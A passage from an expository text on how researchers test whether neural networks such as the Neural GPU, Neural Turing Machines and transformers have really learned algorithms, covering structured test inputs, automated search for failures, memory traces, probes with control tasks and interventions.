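Adding long carries to the training data let the networks handle longer carries, but still only up to a limit. The training numbers had 20 digits, so no carry in training could be longer than that. The retrained networks usually handled carries of 20 digits but failed on carries of 30. One would expect this if the new examples had taught them to carry further but not how to carry any distance.

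Multiplication also had a different fault. One network made errors on fewer than 1% of random pairs of 100-digit numbers. But when Price and colleagues padded single digits to 100 digits with leading zeros, a trained network failed on 38 of the 100 possible pairs. It multiplied 2 by 2 correctly, but when each 2 had 99 zeros in front of it, the answer contained a string of stray digits among the zeros. Random tests would almost never include such a case, because two random 100-digit strings would both begin with 99 zeros only about once in $10^{198}$ tests.

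Networks trained with different random seeds failed on different padded pairs, so averaging their outputs could fix those errors. Averaging could not fix the failures on long carries, because all the networks shared them.

A later version of the network did better on random inputs but still made errors. *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning* (Freivalds and Liepins, 2017) describes five networks trained to multiply binary numbers of up to 20 bits. All five got more than 90% of the output bits right when multiplying random 2,000-bit numbers, and the best got 19 of 1,024 products wrong. Most of the networks also made a few errors on short inputs, sometimes including examples from the training data. Freivalds and Liepins concluded that they had not yet met their standard for inferring an algorithm, which is to handle inputs of any length without a single error.

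### Parity by counting

The carry test worked because arithmetic has an obvious rare step. For other tasks, a tester can start from a plausible shortcut and look for inputs where the shortcut and the intended rule would give different answers.

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) did this with transformers in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*. A recurrent network can follow a finite automaton one step at a time, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers, often far fewer than the symbols in the input. Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if it needs many fewer layers than the automaton takes steps. Such a solution can be exactly right on every input of the length it was built for, so it isn't necessarily a shortcut in the sense used here for memory-augmented networks.

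One such solution combines steps. In the parity task, a 1 means "change the answer" and a 0 means "leave it alone". Two 1s in a row amount to "leave it alone", so the network can reduce each pair of neighbouring symbols to a single instruction, then combine those instructions in pairs, and so on. An input of 100 symbols takes seven rounds instead of 100 steps. Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer can simulate any finite automaton this way, with a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of the input length.

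A still shallower solution for parity is to count all the 1s and then decide whether the total is even. This always works if both steps are exact, but a network that has learned the decision separately for each total may fail on totals that were rare in training. Only about one in 62,000 uniformly random strings of 100 symbols contains more than seventy 1s, but nearly all strings do if the tester makes each symbol a 1 with probability 0.8.

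Liu and colleagues trained transformers on 19 automata with random inputs of length 100. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs scored above 99% on new random inputs. But on parity, accuracy fell as the proportion of 1s moved away from that in training, and it varied with the number of 1s, as the counting explanation predicts. An LSTM stayed at 100%. The test inputs were no longer than the training inputs, so the transformer's drop in accuracy was not a failure of length generalisation.

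The same test would suit a Neural Turing Machine, which could count by moving its head one slot for every 1 and then learn which slots correspond to an even count. On random strings, its answers could match those of a network that stores one bit and flips it at each 1.

### Remembering one bit

The same group later designed a task that tests almost nothing but memory. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) introduced flip-flop language modelling, in which each instruction is followed by a bit. The instruction "w" means write the bit, "i" means ignore it, and "r" means the network must supply the bit most recently written. In "w 0 i 1 i 0 r", the next symbol must be 0.

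The transformers and LSTMs trained on strings of 256 instructions (512 symbols), of which about 80% were "ignore" and 10% were "write". They were then tested on sparse strings, with 98% "ignore" instructions, and dense strings, with only 10%. Both kinds could have appeared in training but were very unlikely to.

For a read well into a string in the training data, the chance that the previous 100 instructions include no write is $0.9^{100}$, or about one in 38,000. In the sparse strings, where 1% of instructions are writes, the chance is $0.99^{100}$, or 37%. The same number of reads therefore includes thousands of times more cases that test whether a network can hold a bit for 100 instructions.

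The transformers appeared to have learned the task perfectly when Liu and colleagues tested them on ordinary strings. On the sparse and dense strings they made scattered errors, at rates that varied widely between seeds and even between stages of the same training run. The errors on dense strings rule out the simple explanation that the networks could only retain a bit for a short time. The LSTM made no errors in any of 100 runs, although it had only a twentieth of the training data.

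Liu and colleagues trained 10,625 transformers to try to remove the errors. Changes to the design reduced them, but including sparse and dense strings in training worked best. Even then, only six of 25 runs showed no errors. As with the long carries, a structured test becomes less informative once its inputs are in the training data, because a network can learn to pass it without learning to handle other rare inputs correctly.

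### Histories that should be equivalent

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, proposed a testing method that does not start from a particular shortcut. It relies on the Myhill–Nerode theorem about finite automata. In the smallest automaton for a task, two histories lead to the same state exactly when the same continuations are possible after both. A tester can therefore check whether a network accepts the same continuations after histories that lead to the same state, and whether it distinguishes histories that lead to different states.

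The flip-flop is a small example because its automaton has to remember only whether the stored bit is 0 or 1. One faulty network might answer every read with the last bit in the input, even if the instruction was to ignore that bit. Another might accept either bit after any read. The table shows which reads each network would accept.

| History | Stored bit | Correct | Uses the last bit | Accepts either bit |
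|---|---|---|---|---|
| w 1 | 1 | r 1 | r 1 | r 0, r 1 |
| w 0 w 1 | 1 | r 1 | r 1 | r 0, r 1 |
| w 1 i 0 | 1 | r 1 | r 0 | r 0, r 1 |
| w 0 | 0 | r 0 | r 0 | r 0, r 1 |

The first three histories are equivalent. The network that uses the last bit treats "w 1" and "w 1 i 0" differently, so it fails the test of equivalent histories, but it distinguishes "w 1" from "w 0", which are not equivalent. The network that accepts either bit treats all the equivalent histories alike but cannot distinguish "w 1" from "w 0". A tester needs both tests because each network passes one of them.

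The choice of histories also matters. Comparing "w 1" with "w 0 w 1" would not expose the network that uses the last bit, because the last bit is the stored bit in both. Looking only one symbol ahead would expose neither network, because all three instructions can follow every history in the table and the difference appears only after a read.

Vafa and colleagues use a version of Connect Four to show how misleading it can be to judge a model by its next symbol. Players keep dropping discs until the board is full, and a move is legal if its column has space. With seven columns of 1,000 spaces each, a model that picks columns at random, without any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

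They applied their tests to transformers trained on routes through Manhattan, each given as a starting point, a destination and a list of turns. Nearly 100% of the next turns the networks predicted were legal, and a network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places. But when two partial routes had reached the same junction and had the same destination, this network accepted the same continuations only 10% of the time. A network trained on random walks did so 50% of the time, although it almost always told different situations apart.

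These scores depend on a threshold. Vafa and colleagues counted a continuation as accepted if the network gave each of its turns a probability of at least 1%, so a small difference in the probability of an unlikely turn could make a pair fail. To test whether these failures mattered, they forced the networks to take detours. With a 1% chance of a random detour at each turn, the shortest-route network's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. The random-walk network still produced valid routes 97% of the time when the chance was 50%. The low equivalence-test score therefore reflected a practical weakness in the shortest-route network but greatly overstated the weakness of the random-walk network.

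The tests can also give evidence in a network's favour. Two transformers trained on the board game Othello, one on championship games and one on artificial games, looked similar when judged by their next moves. The one trained on artificial games did well on both new tests and still played almost perfectly after forced moves, while the one trained on championship games failed.

Researchers could use the same method on a Neural Turing Machine that copies sequences of vectors. Suppose the network is given 101 and 001 in one run, and 110 and 001 in another. Once it has output the first vector, the two histories are equivalent, because only 001 remains to be copied. If the rest of the output still depends on the first vector, the network is not carrying out the copying program cleanly. The earlier experiments that inserted irrelevant sentences into bAbI stories used the same principle, since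 the added sentences should not have changed the answer.

### Learning a new task from the same state

Some faults appear only when a network has to apply what it has learned to a new task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) therefore gave trained networks a little further training on new tasks. If a network organises its inputs by the true state, its predictions on these tasks should agree for inputs in the same state and usually differ for inputs in different states.

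Vafa and colleagues' main example was a transformer trained on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted orbits accurately, including those in solar systems outside its training data. They then trained it further to output the gravitational force on a planet at each point of its orbit. Its force predictions were poor, and the formula that best described them did not resemble Newton's law of gravity. The formula also changed with the sample of solar systems.

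This is good evidence against the claim that the network had learned Newtonian mechanics in a form it could readily reuse, but it doesn't cast doubt on whether the network predicts orbits correctly. The simulation left out the forces between planets, so every orbit followed a regular curve around its sun. A network could predict the orbit from the shape of that curve without calculating a force, much as Kepler did before Newton. The method also changes the network's parameters, so it tests how a network learns as well as what it had already learned.

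### Letting a program find the hard inputs

A tester can also search for failures automatically. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 transformers to continue chess games, then made them play against a program designed to provoke illegal moves. On each turn, the program chose the legal move after which the network gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. Because the program needed these probabilities, the test used slightly more than output-only evidence.

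The networks with the most training data made legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time on ordinary test games. One of them had been trained on ten million random games by the usual method of predicting the next symbol. Balogh and Jelasity started 1,000 games against it from different openings. A random opponent provoked an illegal move in 67% of them, and the search program did so in 97%.

A network trained on 16 million human games seemed much less likely to break the rules. The search program succeeded in under 40% of games, a random opponent in 11%, and an opponent that always played the move the network thought least likely in about 7%. But when the games started from 60 random legal moves instead of a familiar opening, the search program succeeded 86% of the time. A tester who used only the weakest opponent and familiar openings could have concluded that this network nearly always follows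 the rules.

Automatic search reduces the need to guess the shortcut in advance but doesn't remove it, because the tester still chooses the starting positions, the search method and how far ahead to look. If a search finds nothing, that is evidence against a shortcut only to the extent that the same search succeeds at finding known faults.

### Recent tests of networks with memory

Memory researchers have adopted some of these ideas. *Tasklets* (2026) collects small tests that earlier researchers used for new sequence networks, including flip-flop strings, nested brackets, and the copying and associative recall tasks from the Neural Turing Machine experiments. Using the same tests for every design makes comparisons easier, but how strongly each test supports a claim still depends on its inputs.

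Random inputs remain common. In Faria and Candido Junior's comparison of Neural Turing Machines, each network had to solve 10,240 random binary additions. If the two numbers in each sum were equally long, the expected number of carries of 20 bits or more in the whole test would be only about 0.1, so the perfect scores are almost no evidence that the networks can handle long carries. Adding a few dozen sums chosen to produce long carries would take very little work.

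Another option is to test every short input. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) does this for nested brackets, using all valid strings of up to ten symbols. With two kinds of bracket, there are only 1,618 such non-empty strings. A perfect score proves the functional claim up to length ten. However, these strings never have more than five brackets open, so the test cannot detect a network that fails when six are open.

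He and Wu (2026), in *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, argue that short inputs can be enough if the network has the right kind of memory. Their network's controller moves counters and looks up what it stored when a counter last had its present value. It receives only whether there is a match and what was stored, not the value itself, so its next action depends on which of a fixed number of situations it is in. Reversing a string involves eight situations, all of which occur in inputs of length 2. For binary addition, all the situations occur by length 9. One network, trained on strings of at most five symbols and then given larger counters, reversed a string of a million symbols without error.

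Length 9 is not a sufficient test for addition in general. He and Wu's proof applies to a network that makes the same moves and writes as the intended procedure on all the short inputs, and correct answers alone do not show that a network does this. They also proved that some length is sufficient when only answers are checked, but that length increases with the number of states the controller can have. This guarantee therefore depends on knowing an upper limit on the number of states, as do complete test suites for finite automata.

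It also excludes networks such as the Neural GPU, whose cells hold numbers that can vary continuously. A carry might therefore fade a little with each column it crosses, so every extra column would put the network in a state that shorter carries had never produced.

### What one failure refutes

A single wrong answer within the stated limit refutes the functional claim. The Neural GPU that failed on padded digits had not learned to multiply all 100-digit numbers, even though it was right on more than 99% of random ones. The distributional claim still holds, because such failures are too rare among random inputs to affect it. The failure rate on structured inputs also doesn't estimate how often a user would get a wrong answer, since users don't choose inputs the way the tester did.

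The mechanistic claim is harder to refute, because a network can fail on long carries whether it uses a shortcut or applies the intended procedure badly. One network might use a shortcut, deciding each digit by looking only at the previous eight columns. Another might pass the carry from column to column, as a person does, but with a signal that becomes too weak after eight columns. Both could give the same answers.

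Passing a structured test is weaker evidence than failing one, because a pass rules out only the shortcuts that would fail on those inputs. Price and colleagues' multiplication results show the problem, since a tester checking long carries would have no reason to try 2 × 2 with 99 zeros in front of each digit. Passing tests aimed at several shortcuts is much better evidence than a high score on random inputs, but nobody has a complete list of the shortcuts a network might learn.

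### People also slip on long carries

A defender of the Neural GPU could reply that people also make mistakes in long additions, yet nobody concludes that they haven't learned to add. The starting point of He and Wu, that a child who can add small numbers can add numbers of any length, is true only if we ignore such mistakes. The defender might say that, to be fair, we should make the same allowance for a network.

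The reply that people also make mistakes fails for the functional claim, which concerns whether the answers are right, because a person who makes mistakes does not satisfy that claim either. The reply is stronger for the mechanistic claim, since people can follow a procedure and still get wrong answers.

But the network's errors on long carries are too frequent to be occasional slips, so the length of the carry itself must have caused them. A random sum of two 100-digit numbers contains about 50 carries, so a network must handle each carry correctly about 99.98% of the time to get 99% of such sums entirely right. If its errors were independent slips, it would fail on a nine-digit carry only about 0.2% of the time. Most of the 1,121 networks failed at least half the time by that length.

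A person who knows the rule for addition can also explain it, rework a sum they got wrong and usually find the column with the mistake. A trained Neural GPU gives the same wrong answer each time it receives the same sum. Explanations and written working are therefore part of the evidence that a person has learned to add, and a list of the network's answers contains nothing comparable.

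## Evidence from reading the memory and internal states

Researchers can inspect a memory-augmented network's memory to see part of how it computes its answers, which the answers alone don't show. A memory trace is a step-by-step record of where the network wrote and read, and of what it stored. Two networks that always give the same answers can leave different traces, so a trace bears directly on the mechanistic claim. Researchers still have to infer a procedure from the pattern in the trace, often using only one or two inputs.

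### Traces of copying, recalling and counting

Graves and colleagues plotted a trace of their Neural Turing Machine copying one sequence. The network wrote each input vector almost entirely to a single slot, then moved one slot along. During the output it read the same slots in the same order, and the vectors it read matched those it had written. They summarised this procedure in pseudocode, in which the network returns to the starting slot at the delimiter before it begins reading.

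The trace rules out a network that scatters vectors over any free slots and finds them again by position tags. But a network could fill consecutive slots and find each one by its tag, and its weightings would look the same. The gate values would distinguish the two, because they show whether a head is stepping along or looking up content, but the published plots leave them out. The results on longer sequences are evidence against tags. Tags for positions 21 to 50 would never have come up in training, so a network that relied on them would probably not have copied 50 vectors with so few mistakes. Together, the trace and the length test support stepping through slots better than either does alone.

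In the repeat-copy task, the read head appeared to pass through one extra memory slot on its way back to the start, which Graves and colleagues compared to a "goto" statement in a program. The trace does not show how the network counts the repeats, and its counting failed when it was given more repeats than in training.

In the traced episode of associative recall, where the answer is the item after the query, the network wrote to memory at each delimiter between items, when there was no data to store. Graves and colleagues concluded that it was storing a compressed summary of the item it had just read. On their account, when the query arrives, the network computes the same summary, finds the match by content and moves one slot forward, where the next item begins. This would explain why the read head seemed to jump straight to the answer. If they are right, the network should confuse items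 with nearly identical summaries. A tester could check this with lists of near-duplicates.

A trace can also explain a mistake. In another task, the network predicted the next bit of a 200-bit sequence in which the probability of a 1 depended on the previous five bits. The best possible predictor counts how many 1s and 0s have followed each five-bit context and estimates

$$P(1) = \frac{N_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}}{N_1 + N_0 + 1}$$

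so three 1s and one 0 give 0.7. Whenever a context came up again, the network read the same slot as before and wrote to it at the next step, and what it added after a 1 was roughly the opposite of what it added after a 0. Graves and colleagues inferred that the slots served as counters. At one clearly bad prediction, the context was 01101 but the network appeared to have read the slot for 01111. The error is what one would expect from a network that keeps counters and occasionally looks up the wrong one.

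### Why the sorting account is incomplete

For sorting, Graves and colleagues also tested their interpretation of the trace with a calculation. Each of the 20 vectors had a priority drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and the network had to output the top 16 in order. The researchers suspected that it used the priority to decide where to write each vector. A linear function of the priority, fitted to the observed write locations, matched them closely, and the network then read the locations in increasing order. On this account, the network sorts the vectors by where it writes them and never compares two priorities.

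Programmers know this as the first half of a bucket sort. The second half deals with items that land in the same bucket, and the linear function has nothing to say about those. Suppose that the network makes one sharp write per vector and that the function spreads the priorities evenly over all 128 slots. The chance that no two of the 20 vectors share a slot is

$$\prod_{i=0}^{19}\left(1-\frac{i}{128}\right) \approx 0.21$$

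so two vectors would share a slot in about 79% of inputs. The four vectors with the lowest priorities never appear in the output, and a clash among them does no harm. A clash that involves at least one of the other 16 still happens about 73% of the time. If the network used only half of the memory, two vectors would share a slot in about 96% of inputs.

When two vectors share a slot, the later write either erases the earlier vector or adds to it, and a single read cannot return both. A network that only placed vectors according to the linear fit would therefore get most inputs at least partly wrong. The fit describes where the vectors usually go, but a network that sorts reliably must be doing something else as well.

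Both assumptions may be false. Graves and colleagues used eight read heads and eight write heads with a feedforward controller, and five of each with an LSTM controller. They needed the eight for the best performance. Several write heads could store one vector in more than one place, or spread it over neighbouring slots so that two close priorities stay distinct. Either would be a different procedure from the one the fit suggests, and the claim that the network "sorts by writing to a location proportional to priority" would be incomplete.

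Clustered priorities would be a good test. If all 20 lay between 0.50 and 0.55, the linear function would send the vectors to about four slots, and most would be lost or mixed together. A network that compares priorities with one another would have much less trouble. Success would show that the linear fit holds only for well-spread inputs. Failure would be harder to interpret, because a network could also compare priorities but too coarsely to tell 0.51 from 0.52.

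### A counter described as a stack

An accurate trace of a network's memory use can still be given a misleading label. In *Learning Operations on a Stack with Neural Turing Machines*, Deleu and Dureau (2016) trained a Neural Turing Machine to judge whether strings containing one kind of bracket were balanced. The read head moved one way at every opening bracket and back at every closing one, while the network wrote almost nothing to memory. They described this behaviour as emulating a stack.

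With one kind of bracket, every item on the stack is the same, so only the height of the stack matters. Suzgun and colleagues pointed out that counting is enough for this task. The trace is consistent with a counter whose value is the position of the read head, and it is not evidence that the network could handle two kinds of bracket.

Head movements alone cannot fully explain even the counter, because the contents of the memory must also matter. The controller receives the current symbol and the contents of the slot it reads, but not the head's position. The position can therefore affect the answer only if the slots contain different things, either from the start or because of the few small writes. The network also kept rejecting a string after an unmatched closing bracket, although its controller had no hidden state to store that fact.

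The network made no errors on strings much longer than those in training, and its performance began to decline at about 120 pairs of brackets. Deleu and Dureau thought the head was probably running out of slots, since there were 128. That is unlikely if they drew the long strings in the same way as the training strings. A random balanced string of 120 pairs reaches an average maximum depth of only about 18, and even the most deeply nested one would fit in the memory. Small errors in the head's movement are a more plausible cause. A tester could check the counter with 128 opening brackets in a row. Because the memory wraps round, a head that moved in exact steps would return to where it started, and the network might judge the string balanced.

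### Stacks that the network does not use

A network trained with a stack may not learn to use it as one. Hao, Merrill and colleagues (2018), in *Context-Free Transductions with Neural Stacks*, trained stack networks with two kinds of controller. The linear controller has no hidden state, so the stack is its only memory, while the LSTM controller can also store information in its own state. They trained ten networks for each condition, tested them on strings about twice as long as those in training, and plotted what some of them pushed and popped.

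| Task | Controller | What the stack did | Median accuracy | Without a stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a string | Linear | Stored every symbol, then released them | 100.0% | Not tested |
| Reversing a string | LSTM | Pushed and popped at a steady rate throughout | 71.0% | 68.6% |
| Delayed parity | Linear | Held the current parity | 100.0% | Not tested |
| Predicting closing brackets | Linear | Never popped | 80.3% | 60.5% |
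| Predicting closing brackets | LSTM | Little, to judge by the scores | 86.8% | 85.8% |

The reversal traces with the linear controller are convincing because Hao and colleagues also changed the task. When only some symbols belonged in the output, the network pushed only those onto the stack. For the input 223030123112, where only 0s and 1s belonged in the output, it stored those five symbols and returned 11100. The stack held what each version of the task required, which is stronger evidence than a single trace that looks right.

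For brackets, the linear controller used the top of the stack as a small scratchpad. This was useful, since its training accuracy was 97.0% and a network with no memory could reach only 71.9%. (In training, 43.8% of opening brackets were followed immediately by their partner, and guessing is right for half of the rest.) But the controller never popped, so it could not uncover earlier brackets, and each vector on its stack had only two numbers. The trace explains why accuracy fell on deeper strings.

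Using the stack as a scratchpad can be a correct general procedure. For parity, the network only has to remember one bit, so it can push a vector that stands for "even" or "odd". A trace showing this counts against the claim that the network used a stack to compute parity, but not against the claim that it computed parity, which it did.

Hao and colleagues suggested that networks often don't learn to use the stack because few examples need its full use and partial use helps little, so gradual improvement leads to other solutions first. When an LSTM controller was available, their networks always used its hidden state in preference to the stack.

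### From one trace to five hundred

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Memory Modules on Learning Simple Algorithms*, objected that earlier researchers had guessed at strategies from single examples and then stopped. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the trained network on 500 inputs with the same structure and average the traces.
2. Write pseudocode that would produce the average trace.
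3. Take the contents of one memory slot at one time step from all 500 runs, and label each with the value that the pseudocode says should be there.
4. Plot the contents in two dimensions with t-SNE, a technique that tries to place similar vectors close together, and see whether equal labels form clusters.

The first task was to reverse a sequence of nine-bit vectors. A Neural Turing Machine and a stack network were trained on sequences of up to five vectors and tested on up to ten, and an answer counted as correct only if all of it was right. Both networks generalised. The pseudocode for the stack network pushed every vector and then popped them all. The Neural Turing Machine had 20 slots, and its pseudocode started writing at slot 17, stepped forward and wrapped round to slot 0 after slot 19. At the delimiter, it moved the read head to the last slot written and stepped backwards. For both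 networks, the slots formed tight clusters when labelled with the input vector they should contain, but were jumbled when labelled with a different vector.

The harder task was arithmetic without brackets, in which the network reduces every result to its last digit and "/" means the remainder. For example, in 8 + 6 * 3 / 2 − 4, 6 * 3 = 18, which becomes 8, then 8 / 2 = 0, 8 + 0 = 8 and 8 − 4 = 4. Training expressions had up to 14 plus or minus signs, and test expressions had up to 20. Of the four networks, only the one with a stack generalised. At each plus or minus, it stopped pushing and popped about three items on average, so the researchers inferred that it empties the stack at the end of every term. In their pseudocode, the network pushes the partial term onto the stack whenever "*" or "/" shows that the term will continue, and the controller holds the running total.

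Averaging over 500 inputs is an improvement, because a pattern seen in one trace may be an accident of that input. But averaging can also hide which slots a weighting covers. Wang and colleagues summarised each weighting by its average address. If a weighting is split equally between slots 19 and 0, which are neighbours because the memory wraps round, the average is 9.5, on the other side of the memory. Their pseudocode for reversal crosses the boundary between slots 19 and 0.

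The check in the last two steps is weaker than it looks. The researchers judged the clusters by eye, with no score and no threshold at which a hypothesis would fail. They had also used the same 500 inputs to come up with the pseudocode, so the check was not independent. The mismatched labels show only that the method can reject a value unrelated to the slot. Procedures that put the same value in the same slot produce the same clusters, even if they find the slot or later use the value differently.

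In the arithmetic task, the check also leaves most of the procedure untested. In the pseudocode, the controller holds five variables, but the clusters concern only the stack. That stack never holds more than two items, which would also fit in a Neural Turing Machine's memory, so the account does not explain why the stack network generalised and the Neural Turing Machine did not. The task does not need a stack, because a finite automaton with a few hundred states could do it by tracking the total before the current term, the term's sign, its value so far and the last operator. The clusters are decent evidence that certain partial results were in memory, but much weaker evidence that the network ran the whole program.

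### Reading words out of memory slots

Henaff and colleagues labelled the contents of slots in another way. They trained a version of their Recurrent Entity Network in which each slot's key was tied to a person, object or place, and ran it on a bAbI story. They then read each slot using the network's own output layer, which turns memory contents into answers, and listed the nearest words. Because they did not train a separate model to read the memory, the words reflect a mapping that the network already uses.

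At the end of the story, the slots for all four people and both objects were most similar to the correct place. Mary's slot was most similar to "garden", and so was the slot for the milk she had put down there. Some margins were small. For example, the football's slot had a similarity of 0.135 to "hallway" and 0.056 to "dropped".

The slots for places were less accurate. The bedroom's slot was closest to "hallway", and the kitchen's was closest to "kitchen" and then to "daniel", although Daniel was in the hallway and John was in the kitchen. Henaff and colleagues thought this was probably because the task never asks who is in a room. The network did more than look up one answer, since it had stored where each person and object was before it knew which one the question would concern. But its memory was correct only for the kinds of thing that training had asked about, so it was far from a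 general record of the story's world. This evidence also comes from the tied version, which was built to be easy to read and was not the version that passed all 20 tasks.

### Two ways to work out a sum

Networks do not directly output most of the quantities that a researcher cares about. A probe is a small model trained to predict such a quantity from a network's internal state. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks*, used probes to compare two procedures that always give the same answer. Their network was a GRU, a relative of the LSTM with no separate memory, but no study of a memory-augmented network makes this comparison as cleanly.

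The network read expressions with brackets, such as (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)), one symbol at a time. A recursive strategy works out each bracket separately and stores the unfinished results of the outer brackets. A cumulative strategy keeps one running total and tracks whether the next number should be added or subtracted.

| Read so far | Recursive: value of the current bracket | Cumulative: running total |
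|---|---|---|
| (5 | 5 | 5 |
| (5 − ((2 | 2 | 3 |
| (5 − ((2 − 3 | −1 | 6 |
| (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7 | 6 | −1 |
| (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)) | −1 | −1 |

Hupkes and colleagues trained a linear probe for each column to predict its values from the 15 hidden values of their best network. Across 5,000 expressions with nine numbers, the correlation between predicted and true values was 0.95 for the running total and 0.52 for the recursive values. Another probe predicted whether the network should be adding or subtracting, with 93% accuracy on these expressions and at least 98% on expressions with up to five numbers.

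Comparing the two scores is more informative than the 0.95 alone, because a linear probe that could extract anything from the hidden state should have done well on both columns. The columns often agree, so a state that held only the running total would still help to predict the other column. The 0.52 therefore does not mean that the network was partly recursive.

However, the cumulative strategy did not fit everywhere. Expressions whose brackets pile up on the right, such as (1 − (2 − (3 − 4))), should be easy for a cumulative procedure, because the brackets all close at the end and it never has to recall an earlier sign. But these expressions were hard for the network, and the probes were inaccurate on them. The probes' predictions also changed a little with every symbol, whereas the true total changes only at each number. Hupkes and colleagues concluded that the network roughly approximates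 the cumulative strategy. This is a fair way to state a mechanistic claim, and it is much weaker than saying that the network runs the program.

### How much the probe learns by itself

Suppose a memory slot holds an eight-bit vector and a probe predicts whether the number of 1s in it is even. There are only 256 such vectors, so a large probe could learn the answer for each one. It would then score 100% even if the network had only stored the bits and never computed their parity.

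Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to detect this. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the internal states of ELMo, a language model. They then gave each word a random tag, the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Grammar doesn't help predict the random tags, so the probe has to memorise the tag for each word. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random tags.

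| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes look equally good on the real task, but the large one could have scored almost as well on a task without grammar, so its 97.3% is weak evidence of how ELMo represents grammar. Selectivity can also reverse a conclusion. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because individual words are easier to recognise from the first layer.

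A high score on a control task may reflect the network's state as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a new kind of probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it look unselective, although other results in the paper pointed the opposite way. The paper's explanation is that a random tag depends on the word's identity, which the network's state contains. A control task therefore gives a useful baseline, but it doesn't show exactly how much of the score comes from the probe and how much from the state.

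The right control also depends on what else the probe could be decoding. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which states from a language model's written reasoning would help the model when transplanted into a direct answer. States from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could do well by decoding position alone. The control shuffled the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 of the main probes beat it. Memory-augmented networks need the same precaution, because a probe that predicts how many vectors remain to be copied may be decoding only the position of the head.

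### Recent limits on what a probe establishes

*Excess Separability* (2026) states the now usual view that a failed linear probe shows only that a property is not linearly readable at that point in the network. Hupkes and colleagues instead took low accuracy as a sign that the hidden state lacks the information, but the GRU could in principle have stored its unfinished results in a form that a linear probe cannot read. The low score for the recursive strategy is therefore evidence against a simple version of it, in which those results are linearly readable, and the main evidence for the cumulative strategy is its high score.

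High probe scores can also mislead. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) points out that a linear probe can recover almost any smooth function of the input from a wide enough set of random nonlinear combinations of it. Echo state networks, such as the one Alhama and Zuidema trained on syllables, depend on this. One remedy is to reverse the probe and measure how much of the variation in the internal state the probed quantity explains. Within one family of encoders, the larger ones gave more accurate probes, but the probed quantities explained a smaller share of the variation in their states. An accurate probe may therefore be reading a minor by-product of the state.

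A more demanding test keeps the probe fixed and changes the input. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot-control models, distinguishes "weak decodability", where a probe works on inputs like those it was trained on, from "strong decodability", where it still works after a deliberate change to whatever determines the quantity being decoded. For the arithmetic network, a tester could change the first minus sign in (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)) to a plus. The running total after the 3 should then be 4 instead of 6. A probe that relied on some regularity of random expressions would probably miss the change.

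Even a successful probe does not show that the network uses the information the probe decodes. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) describes informative probes in two models, but intervening along the probe's direction had the expected effect in only one of them.

### Does a decoded action amount to a plan?

These limits matter for one of the boldest claims about a memory-augmented network. Graves and colleagues decoded the contents of the Differentiable Neural Computer's memory in two experiments, and the results of one deserve more trust than those of the other.

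In one experiment, the network read a list of links in the London Underground and then had to follow a route. A probe decoded the link stored in each memory slot as a start, a destination and a line. When applied to the final lookup key, the same probe gave a station and a line but no destination. The slot the network then read held the complete link, ending at Tottenham Court Road. The network had received each link as an input, so the probe only had to identify where it was stored. The trace shows the lookup happening when the procedure needs it.

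In the other experiment, the network moved numbered blocks around a board. It first saw several goals, each made up of requirements such as "block 6 below block 2", and only later learned which goal to carry out. Graves and colleagues could decode its first action from the network's memory when it stored the goal, many steps before it had to act. They concluded that the network had written its decision to memory and so had "learned to make a plan".

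The finding is more interesting because the first action was never an input, but this also makes the inference less secure. By the time the network stores a goal, it has received the board and the requirements, which largely determine which first moves are sensible. A probe might therefore recover the move from a stored description of the situation, even if the network has not chosen one. *Before the Choice* (2026), on similar claims about language models, argues that a deterministic network's later states cannot contain information that was absent from its complete input. Researchers therefore need to show that the network has put the information into a new form, and the essential comparison is with how well they can reconstruct the same quantity without the network.

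For the block puzzle, that means training the same kind of probe directly on the board and the goals. If this probe predicted the first action as well as the one trained on memory, decoding the action from memory would be no evidence of a plan. If it did much worse, the network must have partly worked out which action to take before it wrote to memory.

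## Evidence from interventions on memory and internal states

A probe can decode a value that the network never uses. To find out whether the network uses a value, a researcher can change it and see whether the answer changes.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example of a network that adds three numbers. The network computes three intermediate values: the sum of the first two numbers, the sum of all three, and the third number alone. For the input 1, 2, 3, these values are 3, 6 and 3. The output depends only on the second value. A probe could still read the first value perfectly, which might suggest that the network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third. However, if the first value is changed from 3 to 9, the network still answers 6, whereas a network that added in those two steps would answer 12.

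A researcher can rerun a network on the same input with a single number changed. Few sciences allow such a controlled experiment; a doctor, for example, cannot treat the same patient twice and change only one thing.

### Does the network use its memory?

A Differentiable Neural Computer has two routes to its answer. The controller's output $h_t$ contributes directly, and so does $\mu_t$, which is what the network has just read from memory:

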